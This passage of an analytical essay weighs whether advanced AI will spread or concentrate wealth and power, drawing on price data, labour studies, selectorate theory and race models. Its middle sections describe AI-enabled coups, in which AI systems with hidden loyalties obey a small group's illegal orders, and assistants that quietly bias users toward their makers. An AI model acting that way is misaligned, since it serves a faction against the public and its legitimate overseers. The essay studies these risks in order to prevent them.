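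*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) compares list prices with capability across the models on sale from January 2025 to July 2026, and reports a much slower fall in the price of a given capability. That price drops in steps because developers release better models at similar prices and rarely cut the price of an existing model by much.

| What the measure follows | Period | Approximate fall |
|---|---|---|
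| Cheapest price for GPT-4's score on science questions (Epoch AI) | 2023 to 2025 | 40-fold a year |
| List price for a given capability (*The Price of Intelligence*) | 2025 to mid-2026 | 40 percent a year |
| List price of the same model (*The Price of Intelligence*) | 2025 to mid-2026 | 7 percent a year |

The top two rows differ partly because their methods do. Epoch AI tracks the cheapest way to reach a fixed score, which reflects what a customer would pay if their needs never changed and they switched models immediately. An index of everything on sale better reflects what customers pay if they stay with well-known models. The periods barely overlap, so the fall in prices may also have slowed.

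*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the median list price fell from about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026. Part of that fall may reflect the arrival of many small, cheap models, because a median counts a rarely used model as much as a popular one. The paper also finds that prices range from one cent to $150 per million tokens, and that price trends differ greatly between flagship and economy models.

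Work can become more expensive even as tokens get cheaper. If the price per token falls by 90 percent but an agent uses thirty times as many tokens as a chatbot did, the bill triples. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that AI models' scores on standard tests improve more slowly when spending on running them is held constant. The effect is strong for a test of graduate-level science and much weaker for tests of mathematics and programming. So part of the progress in the most advanced models has come from spending more per answer, which favours customers who can afford it.

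None of these series measures competition directly, because a monopolist also cuts prices when its costs fall. If a 1 percent price cut always raises sales by 2 percent, a monopolist earns most by charging twice its running cost. (With a price elasticity of demand of e, the most profitable price is cost × e/(e − 1).) When the cost falls from $10 to $1, the monopolist's price falls from $20 to $2, while under full competition the price would fall from $10 to $1. Both prices drop by 90 percent, but the monopolist's customers always pay double.

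Low prices might also be temporary. Growiec and colleagues suspect the industry is deliberately keeping them low for now to grow quickly. Sharp and colleagues add that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement between firms. The price data do rule out a developer that holds everyone else back and keeps all the benefit of falling costs, but they don't measure the margin on AI services, which could be 1 percent or 50 percent.

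### How much users keep

The economist Avinash Collis estimates that users received about 93 percent of the gains from generative AI in the United States in 2024. In slides, Collis values the users' share at $97 billion, based on what they would accept to give up AI, and puts American revenue, the other 7 percent, at about $7 billion. Later figures from Brynjolfsson and colleagues give a similar result, with $172 billion of value to American users in March 2026 and $14.2 billion of consumer revenue worldwide in 2025.

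This comparison supports the competitive view less strongly than it appears to. The $14.2 billion excludes what businesses pay, even though almost half of the people surveyed used AI for work. Users' gains should also be compared with developers' profits, not their revenue, and developers as a group may have lost money so far. Their investors have in effect been paying for part of what users receive, and they presumably expect to recover that money.

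The gains are also very unequal among users. In March 2026, users would have wanted an average of $124.50 to give up AI for a month, but half would have accepted about $11 or less. The lower half of users therefore received less than 5 percent of the total value. Frequent use is the best predictor of a high valuation, and income is only a weak one, so this inequality differs from the one in share ownership. In the July 2026 update from Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the total value is still growing because more people use AI, though the value per user has fallen slightly since March.

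### Revenue, chips and owners

OpenAI's sales have grown quickly. Goldstein and Salib cite a March 2026 report that its annualised revenue (one recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) had passed $25 billion. In August 2026, The Business Times put it above $40 billion (*ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*).

Revenue growth alone fits both views, since the competitive future that Goldstein and Salib describe has revenues of $10 trillion per company. Valuations are better evidence of expected profit. In February 2026 Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. An investor who wants 10 percent a year and expects no growth would need Anthropic to earn $38 billion a year indefinitely. At a 1 percent margin, like a grocery store's, that would take $3.8 trillion in annual sales, over 3 percent of today's world output. So investors evidently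 expect much higher margins. They could be wrong, and some people already worry about a bubble. In that case, the gains would go to users at the investors' expense.

The competitive view is weakest for chips. Goldstein and Salib note that Nvidia's margins remain high and that TSMC and ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, have large shares of their markets. Suppose an AI service is worth $100 to a customer and takes $20 of chips to provide. If many developers compete but only one firm makes the chips, that firm can raise its price until the service costs nearly $100. The customer then gains almost nothing from competition between developers, because the chip maker takes what the developers would have earned.

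High margins attract rivals. AMD, Intel and Google are trying to take some of Nvidia's business. Goldstein and Salib say they are agnostic about how it will turn out. Planned spending gives chip makers and cloud companies a lot to compete for. OpenAI has committed to spend $250 billion on Azure alone, nearly twenty times the revenue it expected for 2025.

Whether competition spreads the gains depends a great deal on who owns these companies. An investor with a broad spread of shares, whether a pension fund or a billionaire, does about as well if the money goes to a developer as if it goes to a chip maker. Growiec and colleagues report a Gini coefficient above 0.9 for ownership of publicly traded shares in the United States, and ownership of technology start-ups is even more unequal. Other large technology companies also back the developers. Amazon and Nvidia, for example, both invested in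 OpenAI's $110 billion funding round in February 2026. Competition between companies with the same owners can lower prices, but moving profit from one to another leaves those owners about as rich as before.

### What has happened to workers

The best-known evidence that people are already losing jobs to AI comes from the records of ADP, a company that processes pay for millions of Americans. Three Stanford economists, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, rank occupations by how much of the work AI could do, then compare employment in more and less exposed jobs within each age group. They also compare workers within the same firm, to avoid mistaking an employer's general downturn for an effect of AI. Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, finds that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs is 19 percent below that of their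 peers.

Others attribute the fall to remote work. The jobs most exposed to AI are mostly desk jobs that people can do from home, and a firm whose experienced staff are at home may find beginners harder to train and so hire fewer. Comparing workers within a firm doesn't rule this out, because the same firm can have both desk jobs and jobs that people must do on site. A better test would compare jobs that are equally easy to do from home but differ in how much of the work AI can do. If young people's employment fell equally in both, AI would be an unlikely cause.

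Studies of the whole economy have found little change. Sharp and colleagues cite work by Gimbel and colleagues (2025) that points to relative stability. They also cite studies of exposed industries in which firms hire fewer juniors while the number of senior workers holds steady or grows. Both findings can be true. If young workers in the most exposed jobs were 2 percent of all employees (an invented figure), losing 19 percent of them would lower total employment by about 0.4 percent, which would be hard to detect among ordinary fluctuations. The pattern by age would also fit the example of the lawyers, in which AI does the drafting and experience becomes the scarce part of the work.

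Several studies find that, within firms, AI helps inexperienced staff most. Sharp and colleagues doubt that beginners would still benefit if firms moved from tools to agents. A tool raises a beginner's value by making them nearly as good as an expert, but an agent that does the beginner's whole job does not raise it. Most of the available studies predate such agents.

The labour share is a more direct measure of who gets the income. Korinek and colleagues start from a US share of 60 percent. Barkai found that the US share had been falling for decades before chatbots existed, so a further fall would not by itself be evidence of AI's effect.

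Comparing regions can partly get around this, because a nationwide trend affects all of them. Minniti and colleagues (2025), as reported by Growiec and colleagues, find that AI development systematically lowers the labour share across European regions. This is the most direct evidence for the concentration view, but regions that develop a lot of AI may differ from the rest in other ways, such as having more technology companies and more expensive land. The study also measures where AI is developed, and the labour share might change differently in a region that mostly buys AI from elsewhere. Some of the income that workers there lose might also leave the region.

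### What would tell the two views apart

All of this evidence comes from an economy in which people still do most of the work. That is a serious limitation, because the theory predicts that automation can raise people's pay while some essential task still needs them, but will lower it once none does. Evidence from the first stage is therefore a poor guide to the second. In the example of the lawyers, automating the drafting left them with 99 percent of the cost of a case. If AI could also talk to the clients for $10, the lawyers would get nothing unless they worked for about a dollar an hour.

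The reverse mistake is also possible. In the partly automated economy modelled by Growiec and colleagues, AI's share of income rises for a while and then falls back. A drop in the labour share over the next few years could therefore be temporary or the start of a permanent decline, and we could not tell which from the 2026 figures, even if they were perfect.

Some series would still be much more informative than prices or revenue.

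| Series | If competition spreads the gains | If income concentrates |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a fixed AI task minus the cost of running it | Shrinks soon after rivals catch up | Stays high, or rises after rivals leave |
| Rent for an hour of chip time, compared with the full cost of supplying it | Falls to cost | Stays well above cost for years |
| Profits of all developers after research and training, counting the failures | Close to a normal return | Well above a normal return |
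| Pay and hours in work AI cannot do | Both rise, for many people | Rise for a few, or for nobody |
| Share of all companies, including private ones, that the richest 1 percent own | Steady or falling | Rising |

Low margins at developers and chip makers would be evidence against large rents, but not against the wider fear that AI will concentrate wealth. Even if all these margins fell to normal levels, income could still move from workers to owners, as in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario.

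Pay for the remaining human work is a better guide to whether demand for human work is keeping up with automation. If pay keeps rising as AI takes over more tasks, human work is still the scarce input. If pay and hours both fall while output keeps growing, machines are probably replacing people faster than new demand for human work appears. Hours matter because average pay can rise when the lowest-paid people lose their jobs.

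## The view that concentrated wealth would become lasting political power

Those who expect concentrated wealth to turn into lasting political power think AI would make a few people extremely rich and also weaken everyone else's ability to outvote them, tax them and break up their companies. Governments have always needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies have needed staff. These people have leverage because they can refuse to cooperate, but they would lose it if machines could replace them.

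Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, split the extreme version of this fear into three steps. AI helps one person or a small group gain power, the group uses that power to disempower most other people, and the result becomes entrenched, so nobody can contest or reverse it. A company could become enormously rich without disempowering anyone, and a bad government could still lose the next election. Entrenchment separates this fear from ordinary worries about inequality.

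The world is far from that today. According to 80,000 Hours, over two billion people live in electoral democracies, no country produces more than a quarter of world output, and no company's revenue reaches 1 percent of it.

### Rulers who no longer need their people

Selectorate theory, which political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith developed with colleagues, starts from how many supporters a leader needs. The selectorate is everyone with a say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the part of it whose support keeps the leader in office. In a democracy, this coalition is roughly half the voters, while in a dictatorship it may be a few generals, police chiefs and party officials.

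Suppose a ruler who wants only to stay in power has $1 million, which could buy clean water worth $2 to each person in the country. If the ruler depends on 1,000 essential supporters, each can get $1,000 in cash, so water is a poor way to keep their loyalty. With a million essential supporters, each would get only $1 in cash, so water is the better choice. The ruler would switch from cash to water once there were more than 500,000 essential supporters.

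In *Tanzania's Economic and Political Performance*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested the theory by comparing districts where the president's winning coalition was larger or smaller. They report that districts with small coalitions got more maize vouchers and road construction, which they count as private rewards, while districts with large coalitions got better access to health care and more electricity in homes. In *Political Life Cycles* (2023), Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita found that public goods and freedoms also shrink the longer a leader stays in power, though the size of the coalition matters more. Critics dispute some of the theory's statistical tests and argue that who belongs to a coalition can matter more than its size.

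A dictator with automated weapons and surveillance would need fewer officers and officials, so the winning coalition would shrink. It would not automatically shrink in a democracy, because people without jobs can still vote. So the theory predicts a large effect on dictatorships and a much smaller one on democracies, as long as votes still decide who governs.

The source of a government's money also affects how much it loses through repression. Banning meetings and closing newspapers usually harms trade, which reduces tax revenue, but a ruler funded by oil loses very little.

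In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine expect AI to have the same effect as oil. They think powerful organisations look after people because people bring in money and can threaten those in charge. Governments build schools partly because educated workers pay more tax. If AI companies paid most of the tax, that reason would disappear. Parents might still prefer human teachers, but nobody powerful would gain by paying for the schools.

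Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil in this respect. Oil eventually runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, and an oil state still needs people to run its army and ministries. They add that a state which used its AI revenue to support its citizens might fall behind states that did not.

The evidence from oil supports part of this argument. According to a Brookings review of Michael Ross's book *The Oil Curse* (2012), oil-rich developing countries were about as likely as others to have authoritarian governments until 1980, but 50 percent more likely by the time Ross wrote. Many governments had nationalised their oil industries in the 1970s, so the money began to go directly to rulers. If that explains the change, AI profits may be less dangerous to democracy while they go to private companies, which would weaken the case for public ownership as a remedy.

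The results of oil money have also varied widely between countries. Drago and Laine compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. Both were autocracies whose rulers had been in power since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

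The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, explain such differences by how much each ruler fears being overthrown. Oman's sultan had reason to fear a revolt, and he spent heavily on public services. Their explanation offers hope only while ordinary people can still threaten a government. Drago and Laine think automated surveillance and cheap drones could remove that threat, and a regime could then stop spending.

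Norway, the best-known oil democracy, has a public fund that holds over $300,000 per citizen. About 30 percent of the state's revenue comes from oil, close to the third that the Democratic Republic of the Congo gets from mining, so dependence on resources is a poor predictor of how a state treats its people. Norway already had a stable democracy, a capable civil service and a free press when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

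This is good evidence that established democracies can survive a large new source of income. However, Norway still raises most of its revenue in other ways and needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals and army, so its experience does not show what would happen to a democracy that needed nobody's work.

#### How much of US federal revenue comes from wages

The United States is nowhere near that point. Personal income tax brings in roughly half of federal revenue, payroll taxes about a third and corporate income tax about a tenth. Wages make up about two-thirds of the income Americans report. If they account for the same share of personal income tax, around two-thirds of all federal revenue comes from wages.

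In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario for 2030, capital income rises by roughly 80 percent while total pay stays flat. If tax rates stayed the same and all non-wage revenue grew as fast as capital income, wages would still provide just over half of federal revenue. Even with very fast automation, the US government would therefore still depend heavily on workers in 2030, though full automation would end that dependence.

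Governments also look after people who do not pay for them. Rich democracies spend enormous sums on pensioners, most of whom will never work again, because pensioners vote and because workers expect to grow old. The first reason would still hold under full automation. Being useful does not guarantee political rights either. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners do most of the work but have no vote in national politics, while citizens receive generous benefits. Workers have gained power from their ability to stop working, together with laws that let them organise.

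The right to vote does not directly depend on human labour, but defending that right might. If a government that needed no human labour cancelled an election, a general strike would put no pressure on it. 80,000 Hours gives this as a reason AI-enabled regimes could last, because people with no work to withhold and no useful force of their own would have less leverage than earlier groups without political rights.

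### Companies that use their profits to shape the law

A small group could also gain power without anyone intending it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because neither can function without people. As AI replaces people, that dependence disappears, and votes, strikes and buying choices become less effective. A boycott by people with little money, for example, costs a company very little.

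Their argument about companies starts with a firm that increases its profits by replacing workers with AI. The firm spends part of the extra profit on lobbying and advertising, to make law and public opinion more favorable to replacing people. It already has an advantage, because rules on minimum wages, safety and social security contributions don't apply to AI systems. More favorable rules increase its profits, which pay for more lobbying. Meanwhile, workers and unions have less money and bargaining power to oppose this.

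Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry as a precedent because it spent decades influencing policy and public attitudes. The example can also support the other side, since many governments eventually imposed heavy taxes and advertising bans on tobacco companies even though the companies had plenty of money to fight them.

Such a loop can level off. Suppose each extra dollar of profit buys political favours that bring in another 20 cents, and that this new profit can be spent on favours at the same rate of return. The original dollar then grows to a total of $1.25. If each dollar brought in 80 cents, the total would be $5. Profits would grow without limit only if each dollar brought in at least another dollar. Kulveit and colleagues make a qualitative argument and do not estimate how much each dollar would bring in, so their argument supports the claim that money and influence reinforce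 each other much better than it supports the claim that companies would end up in charge.

One reply is that states can tax companies or break them up. In 1911 the US Supreme Court ordered the break-up of Standard Oil, which had dominated the American oil business. AI companies should be easier to control than many others in one respect, because they depend on a few suppliers and on large data centres that nobody can hide. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia had 83 percent of the market for AI chips in early 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI. A government can inspect a data centre, tax it or cut off its electricity.

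A state could do all of this without human labour, since it could automate its tax office too, but it would still need a reason to act for the public. Kulveit and colleagues warn that taxing AI and paying the money to citizens moves the problem from companies to the state. People who once supported the government with their taxes would depend on it for their income, so officials could punish them by cutting their payments. This might be acceptable if the government remained democratic, but citizens would have more to lose if it did not.

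Rich people have also often failed to rule. Mikhail Khodorkovsky was Russia's richest man when the authorities arrested him in 2003, and he spent ten years in prison. Michael Bloomberg spent around $1 billion of his own money on his 2020 campaign for the US presidency and won only one contest, in American Samoa. Money helps in politics only if it persuades people, and people may take it and still do what they want.

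AI could weaken this objection considerably. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, employed 130,000 people at its peak, according to 80,000 Hours, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. An organiser has to convince that many people that the project is at least tolerable, but could instead pay for AI systems to do the work. Governments would also have AI systems, though, so a billionaire would gain power relative to the state only by getting better systems or using them more effectively.

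Rich and powerful people also compete with one another. Chip makers and AI developers, for example, disagree about how much chips should cost, so they will often want different laws. Their rivalry would continue under full automation, which makes it one of the better safeguards against rule by a single company. But it would protect ordinary people much less. All owners of AI might agree that taxes on capital should be low, and rivals who once promised ordinary people rights in return for their support would have less reason to do so if that support were worth little.

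The most extreme economic route is for one country or company to become much richer than the rest of the world combined. 80,000 Hours explains that the country or company would have to start with over half of world output and stop its technology from spreading, and that it would lose the benefits of trade. If it started with exactly half and grew by 20 percent a year while everyone else grew by 5 percent, it would take about 34 years to reach 99 percent of world output. During that time, rivals could copy its technology or stop it by force. But if it kept its lead, existing governments could do very little about it.

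More moderate changes could also be hard to undo. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop learning skills that they think AI will soon replace. After twenty years without new trainees, a country that wanted human accountants or air traffic controllers again might have nobody to train them. Switching off the AI systems would then hurt the public as well as the companies, giving those companies a strong bargaining position.

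### Seizing control without other people's help

A leader who tries to take over a country illegally usually needs many accomplices. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can delay orders or warn the press. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about what could happen if AI systems did these people's jobs. Hadshar also wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, which summarises the argument, so the two sources are not independent.

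The danger is greatest when three conditions hold at once. First, the armed forces or other key institutions rely on AI for a large part of their work. Second, the AI systems obey a particular person or small group even when doing so is illegal. The cause could be a chain of command that officials openly designed that way, a hidden loyalty that someone gave the systems, or a hack. Third, nobody else has AI good enough to discover the problem or resist.

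Researchers have already trained models to have hidden objectives, but 80,000 Hours describes these as very basic and easy to detect. It also cites a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus of a 30 percent chance that a G20 country will field a fully autonomous lethal weapon system by 2030. A coup would require far more than one such weapon, so the first condition could take much longer to meet.

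Small groups have seized power without AI. About 150 soldiers overthrew the president of Gabon in the 1960s, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. They succeeded because other soldiers did not intervene, often from fear or confusion. But such coups almost never happen in mature democracies. Ten people may be able to occupy a president's office, but they cannot collect taxes or police a large country unless thousands of others keep working, and those workers can stay at home if they regard the new rulers as illegitimate. AI would matter most after the seizure of power, because it could keep the government running without these workers.

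Each proposed safeguard is meant to prevent one of the conditions. Developers could train AI systems to follow the law even when their operator orders them to break it. Armed forces could require several people to approve any important action. Independent auditors could look for hidden loyalties, and better security would make them harder to insert. Governments could protect whistleblowers and give the legislature, courts and auditors access to AI as capable as the executive's, so that no single group had a large advantage.

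These safeguards could shift the danger instead of removing it. Strict government control of developers makes a takeover by company executives less likely, but it could help an official who wants to seize power. Giving more people access to very capable systems increases the number who could misuse them, so 80,000 Hours recommends wide access only where it is safe.

One argument against expecting coups is that the plotters could not fully trust their own AI, which might act against them. This argument could apply even if human labour were no longer necessary, but only while AI remained unreliable. Research that makes AI better at following its operator's wishes would remove the deterrent unless the systems also refused illegal orders.

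Another is that a coup threatens nearly everyone who already has power, including generals, judges, politicians and rival executives, so they have strong reason to stop it. Today they can do so partly by telling their subordinates to disobey. If those subordinates were AI systems under the plotters' control, the opponents would need capable AI systems of their own.

Dictatorships usually end because the ruler dies, allies turn against him, the people revolt or a foreign power defeats him. Stead and Hobbs describe how AI could prevent each of these. A ruler with loyal AI systems would depend less on allies, and the people would have little leverage if nobody needed their work or military service. A ruler with a large enough lead in AI could hold off foreign rivals, and AI systems could keep enforcing his values after his death. A regime would probably need all of these protections at once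 to become permanent. An ambitious heir or a rival with good AI could still bring it down.

### Losing the ability to follow and contest decisions

Voters can remove a bad government only if they find out in time what it has done. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that elections, courts and regulators run on schedules that technology cannot easily speed up. If change came ten times faster than it does today, a four-year term would contain about forty years of change at today's pace. The paper compares this to people living through the last century awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Most of those people would make worse decisions, and many issues would be settled before they had heard of them.

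Speed would favour the people with the best AI systems, because they could still follow events. They could also hide what they were doing, sometimes with a good excuse, since publishing details of a powerful AI system can help others misuse it. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI might write laws too complicated for people to understand. Citizens would then have to rely on an AI system to explain their rights, and that system might be made by the company they wanted to sue.

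80,000 Hours worries that such advisers could favour their makers even if nobody had planned it. If a popular assistant made its maker's case on a merger slightly more convincing, for example, millions of users would hear the same biased advice and few would notice. A biased newspaper has a similar effect, but anyone can read and criticise it, whereas conversations with an assistant are private.

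When it published its profile, 80,000 Hours was unsure whether AI would be much more persuasive than people. The evidence is now stronger. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) reported that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. But the researchers had arranged these conversations, while a political campaign also has to get people's attention and compete with opponents who use AI too.

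AI could also make governments easier to scrutinise. A citizen could ask it to explain a thousand-page bill, check a minister's figures or find the clause that benefits a particular company. 80,000 Hours suggests that it might make more direct forms of democracy practical by summarising what millions of people want. All this would work best if people could compare answers from several independent assistants, so competition between developers would have political benefits as well as keeping prices down. The assistants would be less helpful if they all relied on official data that the government had falsified.

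This loss of control could begin while nearly everyone still had a job, and mass employment would not prevent it. But journalists often learn about secret wrongdoing from an employee who felt guilty about taking part or disliked the boss. Automation would weaken this safeguard, because an organisation with fewer human employees has fewer people who might talk.

Reversing the damage would be hard because people have to notice a problem and agree about it before they can organise, and those who misled them would have a strong incentive to keep doing so. Independent courts or newspapers might still reveal the truth if no one had already taken control of them.

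### How likely experts think this is

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

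| | Catastrophe by 2030, with no new measures | With practical, cost-effective measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics (racing) | 16.6% | 7% |

The 95 percent confidence interval for power centralisation runs from 12.1 to 24.8 percent. The risk's average severity was 3.47 out of 5, just below the highest score of 3.49. Of all the experts, 23.5 percent included it among the three risks that concerned them most, a larger share than for any other risk except weapons and cyberattacks.

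The 18 percent covers more than the chance that a small group will take lasting control. The category also includes unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so an expert could give it a high score because of inequality alone. A harm counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or something comparable to the global collapse of democracy. The financial threshold is less than 0.1 percent of the world's annual output, so an event could meet it without changing who governs anywhere.

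The experts may also have been unusually worried. Each rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk, and some had volunteered for the study. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with a good forecasting record do. Power centralisation was also among the risks the experts disagreed about most, partly because there are no past cases to use in estimating how often it happens. The study is much better evidence that specialists take the danger seriously than of how large the danger is.

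The experts expected practical measures to reduce the chance of catastrophe from racing by more than half, but the chance of catastrophe from power centralisation by only about two-fifths. Some explained that the organisations developing AI are also the best placed to capture its benefits, which technical fixes alone would not change. The comparison is rough because different people rated the two risks and each could imagine different measures.

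## The view that sharing the gains would slow the race

People who want to share the gains from AI for the sake of safety argue that a developer has good reason to skip tests and release early if it expects a rival's success to ruin it. If the gains were shared, the developer would still do fairly well after losing, so it would benefit less from improving its chance of winning. The catastrophe it risks by hurrying would be just as bad, so it would have less reason to cut safety.

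### How much safety a leader can afford

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team chooses any level of safety between 0 and 1, whereas the two developers in the earlier example could only speed up or hold back. A team's safety level is the chance that its AI won't cause a disaster. Teams differ in capability, meaning how fast they could build the first powerful AI if they took no precautions. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins.

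If the winner's AI causes a disaster, every team gets 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e is what Armstrong and colleagues call "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by D. The leader would like to be as safe as it can without losing first place. If it chooses a safety level of s, the second team can do one of two things:

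- It can stay behind, which is worth (1 − e) × s.
- It can undercut the leader. To make up the gap, its own safety has to be just below s − D, and since it would then be the winner, that is also what it can expect to get.

Undercutting is worthwhile if s − D is greater than (1 − e) × s, which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader can therefore raise its safety to D/e, or to 1 if D/e is more than 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and e at 0.5, a leader that chose a safety level of 0.6 would be too cautious, because the second team would get 0.3 by staying behind and almost 0.4 by undercutting. If the leader lowers its safety level to 0.4, both options are worth about 0.2, so the second team gains nothing by undercutting.

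Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering e by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects. Sharing money also lowers e if money is all the teams care about. If the loser would otherwise get nothing and the winner hands over a third of the prize, the loser ends up with half as much as the winner, so e falls from 1 to 0.5. The table shows this example for a lead of 0.2.

| Share of the prize that goes to the loser | e | Leader's safety | Leader's expected payoff | Second team's expected payoff |
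|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0 |
| A tenth | 0.89 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| A third | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Four-ninths | 0.2 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.44 |

The leader does much better by giving away nearly half of the prize than by keeping it all, because it is then five times as likely to have a prize. This is the strongest form of the argument for sharing, because it doesn't depend on anyone being generous. But giving away a tenth of the prize adds almost no safety, so a token share would not be enough. Sharing also adds little safety when the teams are almost level. With a lead of 0.02, the leader's safety is only 0.04 even when e is 0.5.

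To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between zero and a maximum. If the maximum is 2, their formula gives the following chances of disaster.

| | e = 1 | e = 0.5 | e = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 42% | 23% | 10% |
| Five teams | 67% | 45% | 22% |

Lower e helps in every case, but adding three teams roughly cancels the benefit of halving it.

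More surprisingly, the teams are more dangerous when they know more about their capabilities. With two teams and e at 1, the risk is 42 percent if each team knows both teams' capabilities, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and zero if neither knows even that. A leader that can see a rival close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead. A team that doesn't know where it stands only slightly improves its chance of winning by making a small cut in safety.

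None of these numbers come from data, unlike those in the calibrated race models of 2026. The model also assumes that every team believes in the danger. A team that thought disaster impossible would expect a payoff of 1 from winning and 1 − e from losing, so it would drop its precautions for any e above zero. Sharing the gains can therefore make developers more careful mainly if they are worried about disaster.

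### What a windfall clause would do

A windfall clause is a developer's advance commitment to give away a set share of any extremely large profits. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020, mainly for the sake of fairness. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) added the clause to the Armstrong model to see whether it would also make the race safer.

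In their version the money goes to good causes, not to the losing firm. Write t for the share of the prize that the winner donates, and w for how much of a donated dollar's value is lost on the firms. (At w = 0 they like a donation as much as keeping the money, and at w = 1 it is worthless to them.) If there is no disaster, the payoffs are

winner: (1 − t) + t × (1 − w)

loser: (1 − t) × (1 − e) + t × (1 − w)

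The donation is worth the same to both, so the gap between them shrinks from e to (1 − t) × e. The leader's safety depends on this gap as a fraction of the winner's payoff, (1 − t) × e / (1 − t × w), which replaces e in the earlier formula.

If the lead is again 0.2, with e at 0.5 and w at 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.4 without a clause. If the winner has to donate half the prize, the leader can raise its safety to 0.64. Its expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.51 and the second team's from 0.20 to 0.35.

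This works only if the losing firm cares about the donations. When w is 1, the fraction above equals e for any t, so the clause does not improve safety. (Giving money to the public did eventually stop the race in the earlier example, but the developers there had something besides the prize to lose in a catastrophe.) The choice of causes therefore affects safety as well as fairness. A fund for medical research that might save the managers' own lives would probably slow them more than a fund for something they dislike.

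#### When firms would sign

A firm benefits from a safer race whether or not it has signed the clause, so each would prefer to leave the signing to others. Bova and colleagues address this by having the clause take effect only if every competitor signs. A firm then loses nothing by signing if another refuses, and it should sign whenever it would rather have everyone bound than nobody. But a single refusal cancels the whole agreement.

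Suppose two firms decide whether to sign a clause before they know who will lead. With a maximum capability of 2 and e at 0.5, each can expect a payoff of about 0.58 without the clause. If the clause makes the winner give away everything, winner and loser end up equal, so neither has a reason to cut safety and each gets 1 − w. They should sign if w is below about 0.42.

With five firms, the expected payoff without a clause is only about 0.33, so they should sign for any w up to 0.67. That includes cases in which a firm would rather a rival kept the money than have it go to the chosen causes. Bova and colleagues find that this holds generally, because the worse the race would otherwise be, the more a firm gains from ending it.

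Joining late, when everyone already knows who is ahead, can also make sense. A leader that is ahead by 0.2 has an expected payoff of only 0.40, because it has to skimp on safety to stay ahead. With w at 0.4, a clause that gives away 71 percent of the prize would let the leader be completely safe. Its expected payoff would then rise to 0.71, and the second team's would rise from 0.20 to 0.57. Because the teams know the size of the lead, they can also pick the smallest donation that gives full safety.

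Bova and colleagues conclude that firms that signed early would have no reason to leave once they learned their positions. The payoffs in their model don't support this for a firm with a comfortable lead. When e is 0.5, a leader more than 0.5 ahead can be fully safe without any clause, so it would save the donation by leaving.

In the two-firm case, with w at 0.4 and a clause that gives away everything, the leader gets 0.6 by staying. It would get more by leaving whenever its lead was above 0.3, which happens about 72 percent of the time. The firm most likely to win would therefore usually want to leave, and the clause's effect would depend on how well it could be enforced.

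### Gains so large that a bigger share hardly matters

The calculations with a shared prize treat every dollar as equally valuable, but a second billion dollars changes a person's life much less than the first. Drexler's *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018) applies this idea to the enormous growth he expects from AI. "Paretotopian" describes futures that nearly everyone would prefer to the present.

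His 2024 essay of the same title measures value by the logarithm of resources, so every doubling is worth the same. Suppose two states, A and B, each own half of everything today. The table shows how many doublings each would gain or lose.

| | Total resources grow by 50% | Total resources grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| A ends up with half | A +0.6, B +0.6 | A +10.0, B +10.0 |
| A ends up with 90% | A +1.4, B −1.7 | A +10.8, B +7.6 |

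In the left-hand column, A more than doubles its gain by taking 90 percent, which leaves B much poorer than it is now. In the right-hand column, taking 90 percent adds less than a tenth to A's gain, and B is still 200 times as rich as it is today.

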